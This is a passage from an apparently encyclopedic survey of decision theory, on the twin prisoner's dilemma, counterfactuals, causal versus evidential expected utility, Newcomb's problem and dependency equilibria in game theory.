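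Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", and thinks it is just as good as causing for getting a distant bird killed. Unlike causing, it works in both directions, since the double also quasi-causes the traveller to throw. It can also seem to work backwards in time. If a computer model of you runs faster than you do, your choice quasi-causes the choice the model has already made.

Lewis would not be persuaded, because he held that defecting is rational however alike two prisoners are. Each will defect or not regardless of what the other does. Leslie answers with the case of an actor who watches you and tries to push the same button. It would be foolish to defect on the dominance argument then, because the actor would probably copy your choice. Leslie thinks it would be just as foolish against a replica that has matched your movements for hours. But the actor sees your hand, so his choice depends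 causally on yours, and Lewis can agree that dominance reasoning fails there. Lewis and Leslie disagree about whether the replica's choice depends on yours at all.

Leslie says that the double could not fail to throw, "granted that he really was my double". This establishes that the universe can't be symmetrical if only one of them throws. It leaves open whether, if the traveller in fact keeps his stone, the universe would still have been symmetrical if he had thrown it. On Lewis's reading, a small miracle in the traveller's half would have broken the symmetry, and the bird in the other half would have lived. Regan's objection to material conditionals applies here in much the same way.

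The verdict might change if symmetry were itself a law of nature. A miracle in only one half would then make the halves diverge, and each further difference between them would violate the law again. Two small miracles, one in each half, would avoid this. Lewis's ranking puts avoiding widespread violations of law first, so the situation in which both throw would arguably be nearer. Even someone who accepted his ranking could then say that the double would throw.

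Leslie extends the idea to imperfect replicas. He imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a computer model of himself, with payoffs in minutes of freedom: 1,000,000 each if neither confesses, 1,000 each if both do, and 1,001,000 for one who confesses alone, while the other gets nothing. Let q be the probability that the replica would push the same button as he does, whichever he pushed. The expected payoff is 1,000,000q for not confessing and 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q for confessing. Not confessing is better if q is above 0.5005, so a model that goes wrong 8% of the time is easily good enough.

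The calculation is correct if q is the probability that the replica would also have matched the choice Leslie didn't make. A long record of matches shows that the replica has done what he did, but on Lewis's reading it gives Leslie no reason to expect that the replica would have matched the other choice.

Even Leslie limits quasi-causation in two ways. First, the likeness between two people's behaviour must come from similarities in their natures, so two people who both swallow twenty aspirins for quite different reasons don't quasi-cause each other to do it. Second, quasi-causation doesn't extend to the causes of the behaviour. If the same genes tend to produce both smoking and a serious disease, Leslie denies that you could quasi-cause your identical twin to develop the disease by choosing to smoke. But backtracking does extend to those causes. If you would have smoked only with those genes,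 then your identical twin would have had them too. Backtracking alone therefore can't justify the second limit, which Leslie asserts more than he argues for.

### When nothing settles the twin's choice

So far, causes have determined the twins' choices. Leslie notes that quantum physics might mean there is not yet a fact about how someone's brain will behave, and some philosophers think that a free choice must be undetermined until the agent makes it.

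If the agent's choice was undetermined in this way, she could have cooperated given the actual past and laws. Supposing that she did requires neither a miracle nor a different past, which removes much of the reason for changing the laws or the past. We still need to say what her twin does under that supposition, since his choice was undetermined too.

A comparable case is a radium atom in a distant city that decayed at noon, though nothing determined that it would. Would it still have decayed then if you had worn a different coat? Someone who keeps fixed whatever your act doesn't influence will say yes, but someone who thinks chance events start afresh in each imagined situation will say it might or might not have. Hájek's coin in the pub is a clearer case of indeterminacy. Nobody tosses it unless you go, so there is no actual result to keep fixed.

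The twin makes a choice whatever the agent does, so he is more like the atom. If one holds his actual choice fixed while supposing that the agent chose differently, he would still have defected. His choice is then the same whichever option she takes, even though nothing determined it. If one instead lets his choice happen afresh, there is no fact about what he would have chosen, and she can rely only on conditionals about his chances of cooperating or defecting.

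If the twin has not chosen yet, there may be no fact about what he will do. Leslie discusses an atom that decayed in 1940. In ordinary English, it is natural to say that in 1939 it was already a fact that the atom would decay the next year. Leslie regards this as trivial, since it doesn't show that anything in 1939 had settled whether the atom would decay. Similarly, saying after the twin defects that he was always going to defect doesn't show that anything had settled his choice beforehand.

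Undetermined choices also weaken backtracking. Suppose the teacher was equally likely to teach both twins cooperation or both defection, and each twin follows the lesson with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The agent might then cooperate after either lesson, so there is no single lesson to backtrack to. One could weight each lesson by its probability given her choice. If she cooperates, the lesson was cooperation with probability 0.9, and the chance that her twin cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, the chance that her twin cooperates is 0.18.

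The difference of 0.64 is more than the ½ she needs to cooperate. If each twin follows the lesson with a probability of only 0.8, the chances are 0.68 and 0.32, a difference of 0.36, so she should defect. But the figures now measure what her choice would be evidence for, and someone who objects to backtracking will object to using them as the chances of what her twin would do.

### What each reading costs elsewhere

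The table gives the verdicts for deterministic twins who both in fact defect.

| Reading | What differs if she cooperates | Would her twin cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Past fixed | A small miracle in her brain | No |
| Backtracking | What led to her choice | Yes, if the difference reaches him too |
| Laws fixed | The whole past, perhaps very slightly | Only if they would still have been alike |
| Sobel's conditional | Depends on the reading underneath | No, by definition |

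Anyone who adopts a reading for its verdict in the last column also has to accept what that reading implies in other cases. Schwarz discusses Dorr's example of Frank, who has devoted his life to defending the true claim that a certain deterministic system of laws holds. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's reading, if he gave the money, a small miracle would have occurred, so those laws would be false and Frank would have devoted his life to a mistake. This would count heavily against giving if the reading were the right one for decisions, but it is clearly no reason not to give.

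Keeping the laws fixed solves this problem but seems to create a similar one. In a version of the case that Schwarz admits is more far-fetched, Frank has instead spent his life defending a very specific hypothesis about the past. If he gave the money and the laws stayed the same, the past would have been different, and his hypothesis might well have been false.

Lewis's ranking may also fail to keep the past fixed. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that for ordinary thermodynamically irreversible processes, such as ice melting in a glass, the ranking often fails to make later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. One could instead stipulate that the past stays fixed until just before the choice. The twin would still defect, but the fixed past would no longer follow from a general account of which situations are near.

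If we evaluate counterfactuals by interventions, we cannot always infer B from "if A, then B" and A when B is itself a counterfactual, a point Stern takes from work by Rachel Briggs. Suppose that the court did order the execution, so both executioners fired and the prisoner died. The sentence "if X had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true, because setting X to 1 cuts X off from the captain, so X still fires when we then set C to 0. X did fire, but "if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is false, because without the signal neither executioner would have fired. Stern responds by revising the general theory of conditionals so that interventions fit into it.

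Backtracking also has a more practical problem. In the card game, Pete would have played only if he had known that he had a winning card. On a backtracking reading, it is therefore true that he would have won if he had played, but knowing this doesn't help him when he actually holds the lowest card.

Sobel's conditional deals with both of Frank's problems, since neither the falsity of the laws nor a different past would be a causal consequence of his gift. But it also excludes things that matter. If Frank cares about speaking the truth for its own sake, a formula that counts only causal consequences ignores this, because whether a statement is true is not usually a causal consequence of making it. An act is also not a causal consequence of itself, so "if I gave the money, I would give the money" comes out false unless he actually gives it.

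Sobel's own formula uses entire possible worlds instead of separate outcomes, which brings such facts back in. Schwarz points out that a world includes everything that happened before the act, and it is hard to see how the act could cause all of that. If it can't, a world counts towards an option's value only to the extent that the agent already expects to take the option and end up in that world. Suppose she can take either $1 or 50 cents and is 90% sure that she will take the 50 cents. Under the formula, the dollar is then worth 0.1 × $1 = $0.10 and the 50 cents is worth 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45, so an agent following it would take the smaller sum.

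Schwarz thinks Sobel can't have meant this, and suspects he meant only to specify which ordinary reading of "if" he had in mind. If the causal clause excludes nothing that the ordinary conditional allows, Sobel's theory is the familiar one, with the familiar problem of choosing a reading. If it excludes something, the probabilities that the formula uses for an option can add up to less than 1, which pulls the option's value towards zero. The formula could then give cooperating a value below 1 even for an agent who cares only about cooperating and assigns a value of 1 to every world in which she cooperates.

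## Causal, counterfactual and evidential expected utility

A player who knows that her twin nearly always decides as she does could calculate the expected utility of cooperating using either the probability that he cooperates given that she does, or the probability that he would cooperate if she did. These probabilities can be very different if she holds the past fixed when she supposes that she cooperated.

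Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the idea that someone making a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. They distinguish two quantities. If D(O) is how desirable an outcome O is to the agent, the value of an act A is either

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A □→ O) × D(O), or

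V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A) × D(O).

P(A □→ O) is the probability that O would result if the agent did A. P(O | A) is the probability of O given A, which is P(A and O) divided by P(A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper took V to measure how good the news of an act would be, and U to measure how well the act would serve the agent's goals. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility. Maximising U is a form of causal decision theory, and maximising V is evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965.

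The two rules usually agree. For example, studying makes a student more likely to pass. Both U and V reflect this, since passing is more probable given that he studies, and he would also be more likely to pass if he studied. So neither rule supports the argument that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. The rules can disagree when an act is evidence for something it doesn't influence, just as a coin of unknown bias landing heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads but has no effect on that toss.

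### The calculation for near-identical twins

Let p be the probability that the twin acts as the agent does, given either of her acts. With the payoffs from Bonanno's table, V is

- for cooperating: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- for defecting: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating has the higher V when 2p > 3 − 2p, that is, when p is greater than 0.75.

To calculate U with the past fixed, let c be the probability that her twin cooperates, without assuming anything about what she does. Her choice doesn't influence his, so c is also the probability that he would cooperate if she cooperated, and the probability that he would cooperate if she defected. U is therefore

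- for cooperating: 2c + 0(1 − c) = 2c
- for defecting: 3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c

Defecting is better by 1, whatever c is. The value of p affects U only through c. If she thinks she will cooperate with probability x, then c = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). The table assumes that x is ½, so c is also ½.

| p | V of cooperating | V of defecting | U of cooperating | U of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
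| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If p is 0.9 and she becomes 80% confident that she will cooperate, c rises to 0.74. She then has more reason to expect a good result, but U is still 1 higher for defecting (2.48) than for cooperating (1.48).

The rules can also disagree about Whiff and Poof, who have no dominant option. If Poof acts as Whiff does with probability p, V is 10p for pushing and 6p for not pushing, so Whiff should push at any p above zero. Under the causal rule, he should push only if c is above 3/8, as before. Suppose that p is 0.9 but Whiff thinks there is a 10% chance that he will push. Then c is 0.18, so under the causal rule pushing is worth 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 and not pushing is worth 6 × 0.82 = 4.92. Under this rule, but not the evidential rule, Whiff's expectation that he won't push gives him a reason not to push, because it leads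 him to expect the same of Poof.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers in 1969 to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb had devised. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

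Suppose that she cares only about money and that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever option she takes. V is then 1,000,000p for taking one box and 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 for taking both, so under the evidential rule she should take one box if p is above 0.5005. Under the causal rule she should take both, because her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the other box always adds $1,000. Stalnaker suggested using the probabilities of conditionals to get this result in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed his suggestion.

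Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles differ only in "inessential trappings". The dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. With the payoffs used above, each player gets 1 for defecting, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. The 1 corresponds to the $1,000 and the 2 to the $1,000,000. In both problems the agent can be sure of the smaller gain, while the larger one depends on something she cannot influence but that her choice is evidence about. The twin isn't trying to predict anything, but this makes no difference to either calculation.

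In both problems, the threshold for p is ½ plus half the ratio of the smaller gain to the larger. The smaller gain is half the larger one in the twins' dilemma and a thousandth of it in the box problem, so the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.5005.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, recalls his earlier view that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, which accepts only part of Lewis's claim. A dilemma between strangers shows why not all of them are. If neither player's choice is evidence about the other's, p is ½ and defecting has both the higher V and the higher U. The two rules therefore agree, so this prisoner's dilemma lacks the conflict that a Newcomb problem is supposed to create.

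Sobel argues that the converse claim needs a restriction too. Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma only if the predictor and the agent both prefer "one box taken, one box predicted" to "both taken, both predicted". A predictor who cares only about being right would be equally happy with either outcome, so Newcomb's problem with such a predictor isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

Another objection to Lewis is that an agent who expects her twin to match her no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, since she expects only joint cooperation or joint defection. This has some force when p is 1. But the rules already disagree when p is 0.8, and she then thinks there is a 20% chance that the twins will act differently. All four outcomes are possible as far as she knows, which is enough for a dilemma.

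### The formula doesn't choose a reading

Gibbard and Harper's formula for U contains conditionals and doesn't mention causes. For it to have the results above, "if I cooperated, he would cooperate" must not be a backtracking conditional. Gallow illustrates this with someone who took both boxes, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these sentences as true:

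- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, so you would have got nothing.

An agent who puts conditionals of the million-dollar sort into the formula will take one box. Similarly, if the agent in the dilemma reads "would" so that, whichever choice she made, her twin would match it with probability p, then U equals V and she should cooperate when p exceeds 0.75. "Consider what would happen if you did each act" and "consider what each act would influence" are therefore different instructions. They lead to the same choice only if one excludes backtracking. Spencer and Wells do this in *Why Take Both Boxes?* by defining causal expected value with a "non-backtracking" conditional.

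Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the formula favours taking one box even on the standard account of counterfactuals. Gibbard and Harper define a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. Dorst objects that a very reliable predictor must be right in nearly all the nearby possible situations, and for simplicity he assumes it is right in all of them. The predictor has then foreseen the agent's choice in each case, so the box is full in the nearest situation where she takes one box and empty in the nearest situation where she takes both. Dorst values the four possible sums, from nothing to $1,001,000, at 0, 10, 100 and 101. U is therefore 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both.

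Dorst argues that the predictor's reliability extends to nearby situations, because nobody could think he is often wrong in them and still be confident that he is right in the actual one. But suppose he is reliable because he scanned the agent's brain yesterday and would have predicted differently if the scan had shown something different. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest situation in which she chooses differently is one where the scan is the same and her brain departs from its normal course at the last moment, so the predictor is wrong. She can still be confident that he is actually right, because she has no reason to think her brain will actually depart from its normal course. Dorst's supposition therefore tacitly assumes that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently.

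He has a better example against the definition of causal independence. Suppose this is your only chance ever to visit the zoo. If you went today, it would have been true a year ago that you were a year away from going, and if you stayed at home, it wouldn't have been. That fact about last year depends on your choice, though your choice doesn't cause it. The past needn't differ in any interesting sense either, because everything that happened last year could have been the same. So even with backtracking excluded, a fact can depend counterfactually on a choice that doesn't influence it. Like Xanthippe's widowhood, though, the example doesn't support a matching pattern between twins, since what the twin does in his room isn't just another description of what the agent does in hers.

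### Hedden's case for counterfactual decision theory

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that because causation and counterfactual dependence don't always coincide, one should replace causal decision theory with a theory stated in counterfactuals. He prefers the rule of maximising U. Gallow replies that this is already the most popular version of causal decision theory. He finds that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Sobel and James Joyce stated their theories with counterfactuals, and that Skyrms, who preferred to avoid them, accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory.

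Hedden's argument relies on three cases. In one, you want a window broken and don't care who breaks it. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. Hedden thinks this conflicts with the idea that we should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

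Gallow answers by distinguishing two causal relations: causing an event and influencing whether it happens. If you throw, your throw causes the window to break, and you might be to blame for it, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. He argues that "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence, and that its founders sometimes wrote about causing good results but much more often about influence and control. If he is right, the case counts against the slogan about causing good results but not against the theory itself.

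Hedden's case about constitution concerns an act that the agent values for itself. You have an hour before dinner and like going for walks. You also prefer cake to jello, but dinner is already made, so walking won't affect which you get. Walking doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counts only what an act causes seems to leave out what you like about it. Gallow replies that causal decision theorists assign values to combinations of an act and a state of the world, which include the value of the act itself. In his example, a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2 and staying in with jello 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying in is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

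The same reply applies to a twin who values cooperating for its own sake. Defecting is better by 1 in the payoff table, so under the causal rule she should cooperate if the act itself is worth more than 1 to her. But then cooperating would be better for her whatever her twin did, so she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The remaining case depends on how one interprets counterfactuals in a deterministic world. You must take one of two bets, A or B, and you are almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. Let Q be the claim that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you will take bet A.

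| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | win $1 | lose $10 |
| **Bet B** | win $10 | lose $1 |

Bet A looks like the obvious choice. If the world is deterministic, Q is true if you take A, so you win $1, and false if you take bet B, so you lose $1. Yet B pays $9 more than A whether Q is true or false, and you seem to have no influence over the laws or the initial state. Hedden concludes that causal decision theorists must reject A, while his own rule favours it.

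Gallow points out that no one can take bet B while Q is true, so the $10 in the table isn't a possible result. The comparison in that column is therefore meaningless, and the dominance argument fails. In Lewis's theory, the hypotheses an agent uses to calculate an act's value must be compatible with every act open to her, and Q isn't compatible with taking B.

What the agent should do then depends on which conditionals she uses. If she holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ microscopically, Q would be true if she took A, so she should take A. Suppose instead that she holds the past fixed and allows a small miracle, and that she is in fact going to take B. If she had taken A, a miracle would have broken the actual laws. Gallow argues that on Lewis's account the laws in that situation wouldn't entail her choice, so Q would be false and she would lose $10. Hedden thinks the laws there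 would include a special clause for the miracle and so would still entail her choice, but Gallow answers that Lewis counts only regularities as laws.

If P(A) is the probability that she will take A, the bet is then worth

P(A) × 1 + (1 − P(A)) × (−10) = 11P(A) − 10,

and B is worth −1. She should take A if she is more than 9/11 confident that she will, and B if she is less confident than that. This is an odd result, and it resembles the one for Whiff, whose best option under the causal rule also depended on what he expected to do. But anyone who uses the same conditionals in Hedden's formula gets the same numbers, so the case gives no reason to prefer his theory to Lewis's.

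*Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) gives determinism more weight as a reason to change the decision rule. It proposes that how far an agent should follow the evidential rule or the causal one depends on her beliefs about whether facts she cannot affect determine her act. The proposal is meant for both Newcomb's problem and bets on determinism. In the twin case, the verdict would depend on these beliefs as well as on how often the twins' choices match.

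Gallow's reply to Hedden is convincing about the three cases, but he concedes that a rule stated in ordinary English counterfactuals could in principle favour a different act, if those counterfactuals backtracked in some case where the causal theorist's didn't. By definition, Gallow's "causal counterfactuals" hold fixed whatever the agent's choice doesn't influence. So if someone persuaded him that the laws would, in this sense, have been different had he chosen differently, he would conclude that his choice influences the laws.

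This definition excludes a pattern of matching choices between causally independent twins. Leslie thinks that a double's act can depend on one's own without any influence, so he would have to either concede that this dependence is influence or say that he means a different conditional. He could also accept the definition and still ask why a rational agent should use Gallow's conditionals. Stalnaker, Lewis and the others used them, which answers Gallow's question about what causal decision theory is but does not show that the theory is correct.

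### Why a twin might defect

The usual argument for defecting is the dominance argument. The agent cannot affect her twin's choice, and whatever he does, she gets 1 more by defecting.

The argument for defecting needs the assumption that the agent can do nothing about her twin's choice, as an example from Spencer and Wells shows. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist credibly threatens to smash its windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, she would be $10 richer if she hadn't paid. But not paying would be foolish, because paying would keep the windshield intact and a new one costs $1,000. Causal decision theorists therefore apply dominance only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. The twin's choice is such a state, so the argument for defecting still holds.

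Even this restricted principle may be false. Spencer and Wells imagine a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, who offers an agent an envelope containing $40 and two opaque boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. She can take only one of the three. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take box A, he put the $100 in box B, and vice versa. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

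Let a, b and e be the probabilities that he predicted box A, box B and the envelope. U is 100b + 50e for box A and 100a + 50e for box B. Since a + b + e = 1, these values add up to 100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. The envelope is worth only $40, so under the causal rule she should never take it. But if she takes a box, it will almost certainly be empty. Spencer and Wells think she is rationally required to take the envelope, and they also turn the example into a counterexample to causal dominance.

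They nevertheless think that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their new argument depends on whether the agent can be guided by an option's actual value, meaning the value of what would in fact result from it. In Newcomb's problem she knows that the actual value of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher. In the Frustrater's game she knows that at least one of the boxes contains more than the envelope, but she doesn't know which. The twins' dilemma is like Newcomb's problem in this respect. As long as the conditionals don't backtrack, an agent knows that she would get 1 more by defecting, though not whether defecting would give her 1 or 3.

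This is a better argument for defecting than one that rests on the causal rule in general, since it doesn't require the defector to take an empty box from the Frustrater. But someone who reads the conditionals as backtracking will deny that defecting has the higher actual value. On that reading, a player who defects along with her twin would have got 2 by cooperating, not 0. Pointing out that the player can't influence her twin won't persuade someone who reads the conditionals this way, unless they already agree that what a player can't influence should be held fixed.

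Medical examples give her a reason to agree. If a condition causes both an illness and a harmless habit that its sufferers enjoy, giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but wouldn't improve it. Few people would give it up for that reason, even though keeping it may have a lower V than abstaining. Anyone who wants to cooperate with a twin on evidential grounds has to explain why the two cases differ or accept the same verdict in both.

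Ellery Eells tried to avoid this problem by arguing that an evidential decision theorist can agree with the causal verdict. If an agent knows about the common cause, her choice gives her no further evidence about its other effects. The earlier twins each independently follow their teacher's lesson with probability 0.9. If one twin doesn't know what the lesson was, the other matches her with probability 0.82, so V is 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting. But if she remembers that the lesson was cooperation, the other cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever she does. V is then 1.8 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting, so she should defect under the evidential rule too.

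This works only if what she knows about herself accounts for the whole correlation. If the twins are so alike that they also depart from their lessons on the same occasions, her choice is still evidence about his, even when she remembers the lesson. The rules would then still give different answers.

### Why a twin might cooperate

The main argument for cooperating is that cooperators predictably do better. Suppose p is 0.9, and 1,000 players cooperate while 1,000 defect. The cooperators average 1.8, because 900 of them have twins who also cooperate and so get 2 each, while the other 100 get nothing. The defectors average 1.2, because 900 of them get 1 each and the other 100 get 3 each. A player who wants to be among those who do well has an apparent reason to cooperate.

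Causal decision theorists accept these averages but deny that cooperating explains them. Defectors get 1 more than cooperators among players whose twins cooperated, and also among players whose twins defected. Cooperators do better on average only because far more of them have cooperative twins, which they did nothing to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the corresponding reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. It adds that the reply still applies if the predictor is perfectly accurate, since someone who takes one box and gets $1,000,000 would still have done better by taking both.

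The reply is less persuasive against the Frustrater. Everyone who plays his game has the same $40 envelope and the same $100 in the boxes, so those who take the envelope didn't have more money available to them. Yet they predictably leave with $40, while those who take a box leave with nothing. A defender of the causal rule can say that the $100 was in a different place for different players, but she has to admit that players who follow her rule can expect to look in the wrong place. Predictable results therefore deserve some weight, but they don't settle the twins' case by themselves, because there the agent knows which option would give her more if her twin's choice stayed the same.

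Causal decision theorists can also concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should train herself beforehand to take one box. The predictor would detect this disposition and fill the opaque box, so the training would have a causal benefit, even though taking one box would still be irrational when the time came. The same advice doesn't work for twins in separate rooms, because one twin's training to cooperate has no influence on the other and may only make them less alike. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents functional decision theory, in which a twin would instead consider the output of a decision function that both twins share.

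But a teacher who trains both twins influences both choices. If she teaches them to cooperate and each follows the lesson with probability 0.9, each twin's expected payoff is 0.81 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.9. If she teaches them to defect, it is 0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.1. A teacher who wants the twins to do well and follows the causal rule should therefore teach them to cooperate. But a twin who later applies the same rule to her own choice should defect.

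## What players may believe about each other's responses in a game

Most game theorists who analyse the prisoner's dilemma describe two people who know the payoffs and choose once, without assuming that they are twins, and conclude that rational players defect. Bonanno argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from the usual definition of rationality alone. That definition requires only that a choice be optimal given the player's preferences and beliefs, however strange those beliefs are. By this standard, even the followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who predicted that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011, acted rationally when they gave up their jobs and spent large sums on spreading his message.

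A player who cooperates because she believes the other player would match her choice is rational by the same standard, so the argument for defecting needs a further premise about what she may believe.

### The premise behind defection

With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better for Player 1 only if Player 2 would be more likely to cooperate if she cooperated than if she defected, with a difference in probability of more than ½. Neither the payoffs nor the definition of rationality rules this out. The usual argument for defecting rules it out with the premise that he would be equally likely to cooperate whatever she did. This premise is stronger than the argument needs, because defecting is better whenever the difference is below ½.

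Bonanno states the premise without probabilities, much like the independence assumption in his model of deliberation. When a player supposes that she acts differently, she must still consider exactly the same acts by her opponent possible. A player who expects both of them to cooperate, but believes that her opponent would defect if she defected, violates this condition.

### How standard models include the premise

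In 1987, Robert Aumann introduced a widely used kind of model in which each possible state specifies what every player chooses and believes. Players are certain of their own choices, so a player who cooperates considers possible only states in which she cooperates. The model therefore doesn't represent what she thinks would happen if she defected.

Aumann's definition of rationality replaces a player's act with another while keeping her beliefs about the other players fixed. If Player 1 cooperates and expects Player 2 to cooperate, the definition compares her payoff of 2 with the 3 she would get by defecting. Cooperating fails this test whatever she expects Player 2 to do. The definition doesn't mention conditionals, but it assumes that Player 2 would act the same way whichever act she chose.

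Bonanno found only a few attempts to make these conditionals explicit for games with simultaneous moves. In 1992, Hyun Song Shin stipulated that in the nearest state where a player acts differently, she gives her opponents' choices the same probabilities as in the actual state. Exactly the same choices are then rational under his definition as under Aumann's. In 2006, Oliver Board allowed the nearest state to be one in which the opponents also choose differently. Under his definition, a player can rationally cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Board proved that his definition agrees with Aumann's if and only if players believe that their opponents' choices would stay the same.

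Bonanno illustrates Board's definition with a player who cooperates, expects a payoff of 2, and believes that Player 2 would defect if she defected. She is wrong, because Player 2 would have cooperated anyway and she would have got 3 by defecting. Her choice is still rational given her beliefs.

The Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, includes the premise too. It is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing her own strategy while the others kept theirs. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Joint cooperation isn't one, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting alone. In *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn and Radzvilas point out that when game theorists interpret the equilibrium as a set of beliefs, they take causal independence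 to imply that no player treats one choice as evidence about another.

Allowing correlation between players' acts isn't enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Aumann had already proposed correlated equilibria in 1974. In the simplest version, the players agree on probabilities for the possible combinations of acts, a chance device picks a combination, and each player hears only her own part. The agreement is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by ignoring her part. But a player who considers ignoring it still treats the probabilities of the others' acts as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would therefore gain by defecting whenever she is told to cooperate, so joint defection is again the only equilibrium.

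### Learning about a player and changing what he does

The game theorist Reinhard Selten and his co-author Ulrike Leopold treated subjunctive conditionals as a subject in their own right at a conference in Munich in July 1981. Their paper, *Subjunctive Conditionals in Decision and Game Theory* (1982), cites philosophers such as Nicholas Rescher and Pavel Tichý alongside Savage's decision theory. It also cites Selten's chain store paradox of 1978, which is a good example of why a game theorist would need a theory of these conditionals.

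In that puzzle, a chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating it. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store would not fight there, and the last competitor can safely enter. The store then has no reason to fight in the town before that either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. But if the store did fight the first competitor, the second would have to predict the behavior of a store that had just done something the theory rules out. The store may have made a mistake and would behave as predicted from now on, or it may be the sort of store that fights.

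Brian Skyrms holds in *Subjunctive Conditionals and Revealed Preference* (published online in 2022) that subjunctive conditionals are fundamental to rational decisions but need explicit analysis only when they cause problems, as they do in games with successive moves. They also cause problems in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no successive moves, when the players think they are alike.

Robert Stalnaker's work on games separates two questions the second competitor might be asking: what it would learn about the store from seeing it fight, and what the store's fighting would cause. The same distinction applies to simultaneous choices. A player may think that if she found herself defecting, she would learn that people like her defect, and so that her opponent probably does too. It doesn't follow that he would have acted differently if she had. In the passage Bonanno quotes, Stalnaker says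 that one player's choice cannot influence the others' beliefs or actions. That claim still allows a player to learn something about the others from her own choice.

Bonanno uses a three-player game to argue that Player 1 isn't necessarily irrational to believe that Player 2 will do whatever she does, though the belief may be far-fetched. In the example, which comes from Aumann, Players 1 and 2 both went to business school. Player 3 expects them to act alike but can't guess how, because he doesn't know what business schools teach. Game theorists generally accept that this belief can be rational, even though Players 1 and 2 don't influence each other. If Player 3 may believe that Player 2 will do whatever Player 1 does, Bonanno sees no compelling reason why Player 1 may not believe it too.

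This is a good argument that Player 1 may believe in the correlation. But Player 3 is only forecasting, so he needs to know what he could infer about one choice from another, while Player 1 has to compare two acts. Bonanno defines rationality by what each act "would yield", and she may not be able to infer that from a belief that suits a forecaster, just as Pete couldn't infer whether to play from Zack's belief about the card game. So the comparison with Player 3 supports a conditional about what she would learn, but the argument for cooperating needs one about what her opponent would do. Bonanno later excluded beliefs in such correlations from his model of deliberation.

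Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green try to justify the stronger conditional, that Player 2 would have defected if Player 1 had. They distinguish what a player considers possible from what is causally possible, and ask whether the laws of nature could make two players' choices match even though neither choice causes the other. They compare this to quantum mechanics, where measurements on two entangled particles can agree across a great distance. If a law required the players to match, someone who kept the laws fixed would have a reason to assert the conditional. Much the same would be true in Leslie's symmetrical universe if its symmetry were a law. Bonanno grants that the idea may be coherent but controversial. It does not apply to two people who took the same course at business school, because no law requires their choices to match.

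### Dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Wolfgang Spohn (2007) proposes an equilibrium in which players may treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. He considers two players, Ann and Bob, and assigns a probability to each combination of their acts. These probabilities describe what others believe about the players and don't mean that Ann and Bob choose at random.

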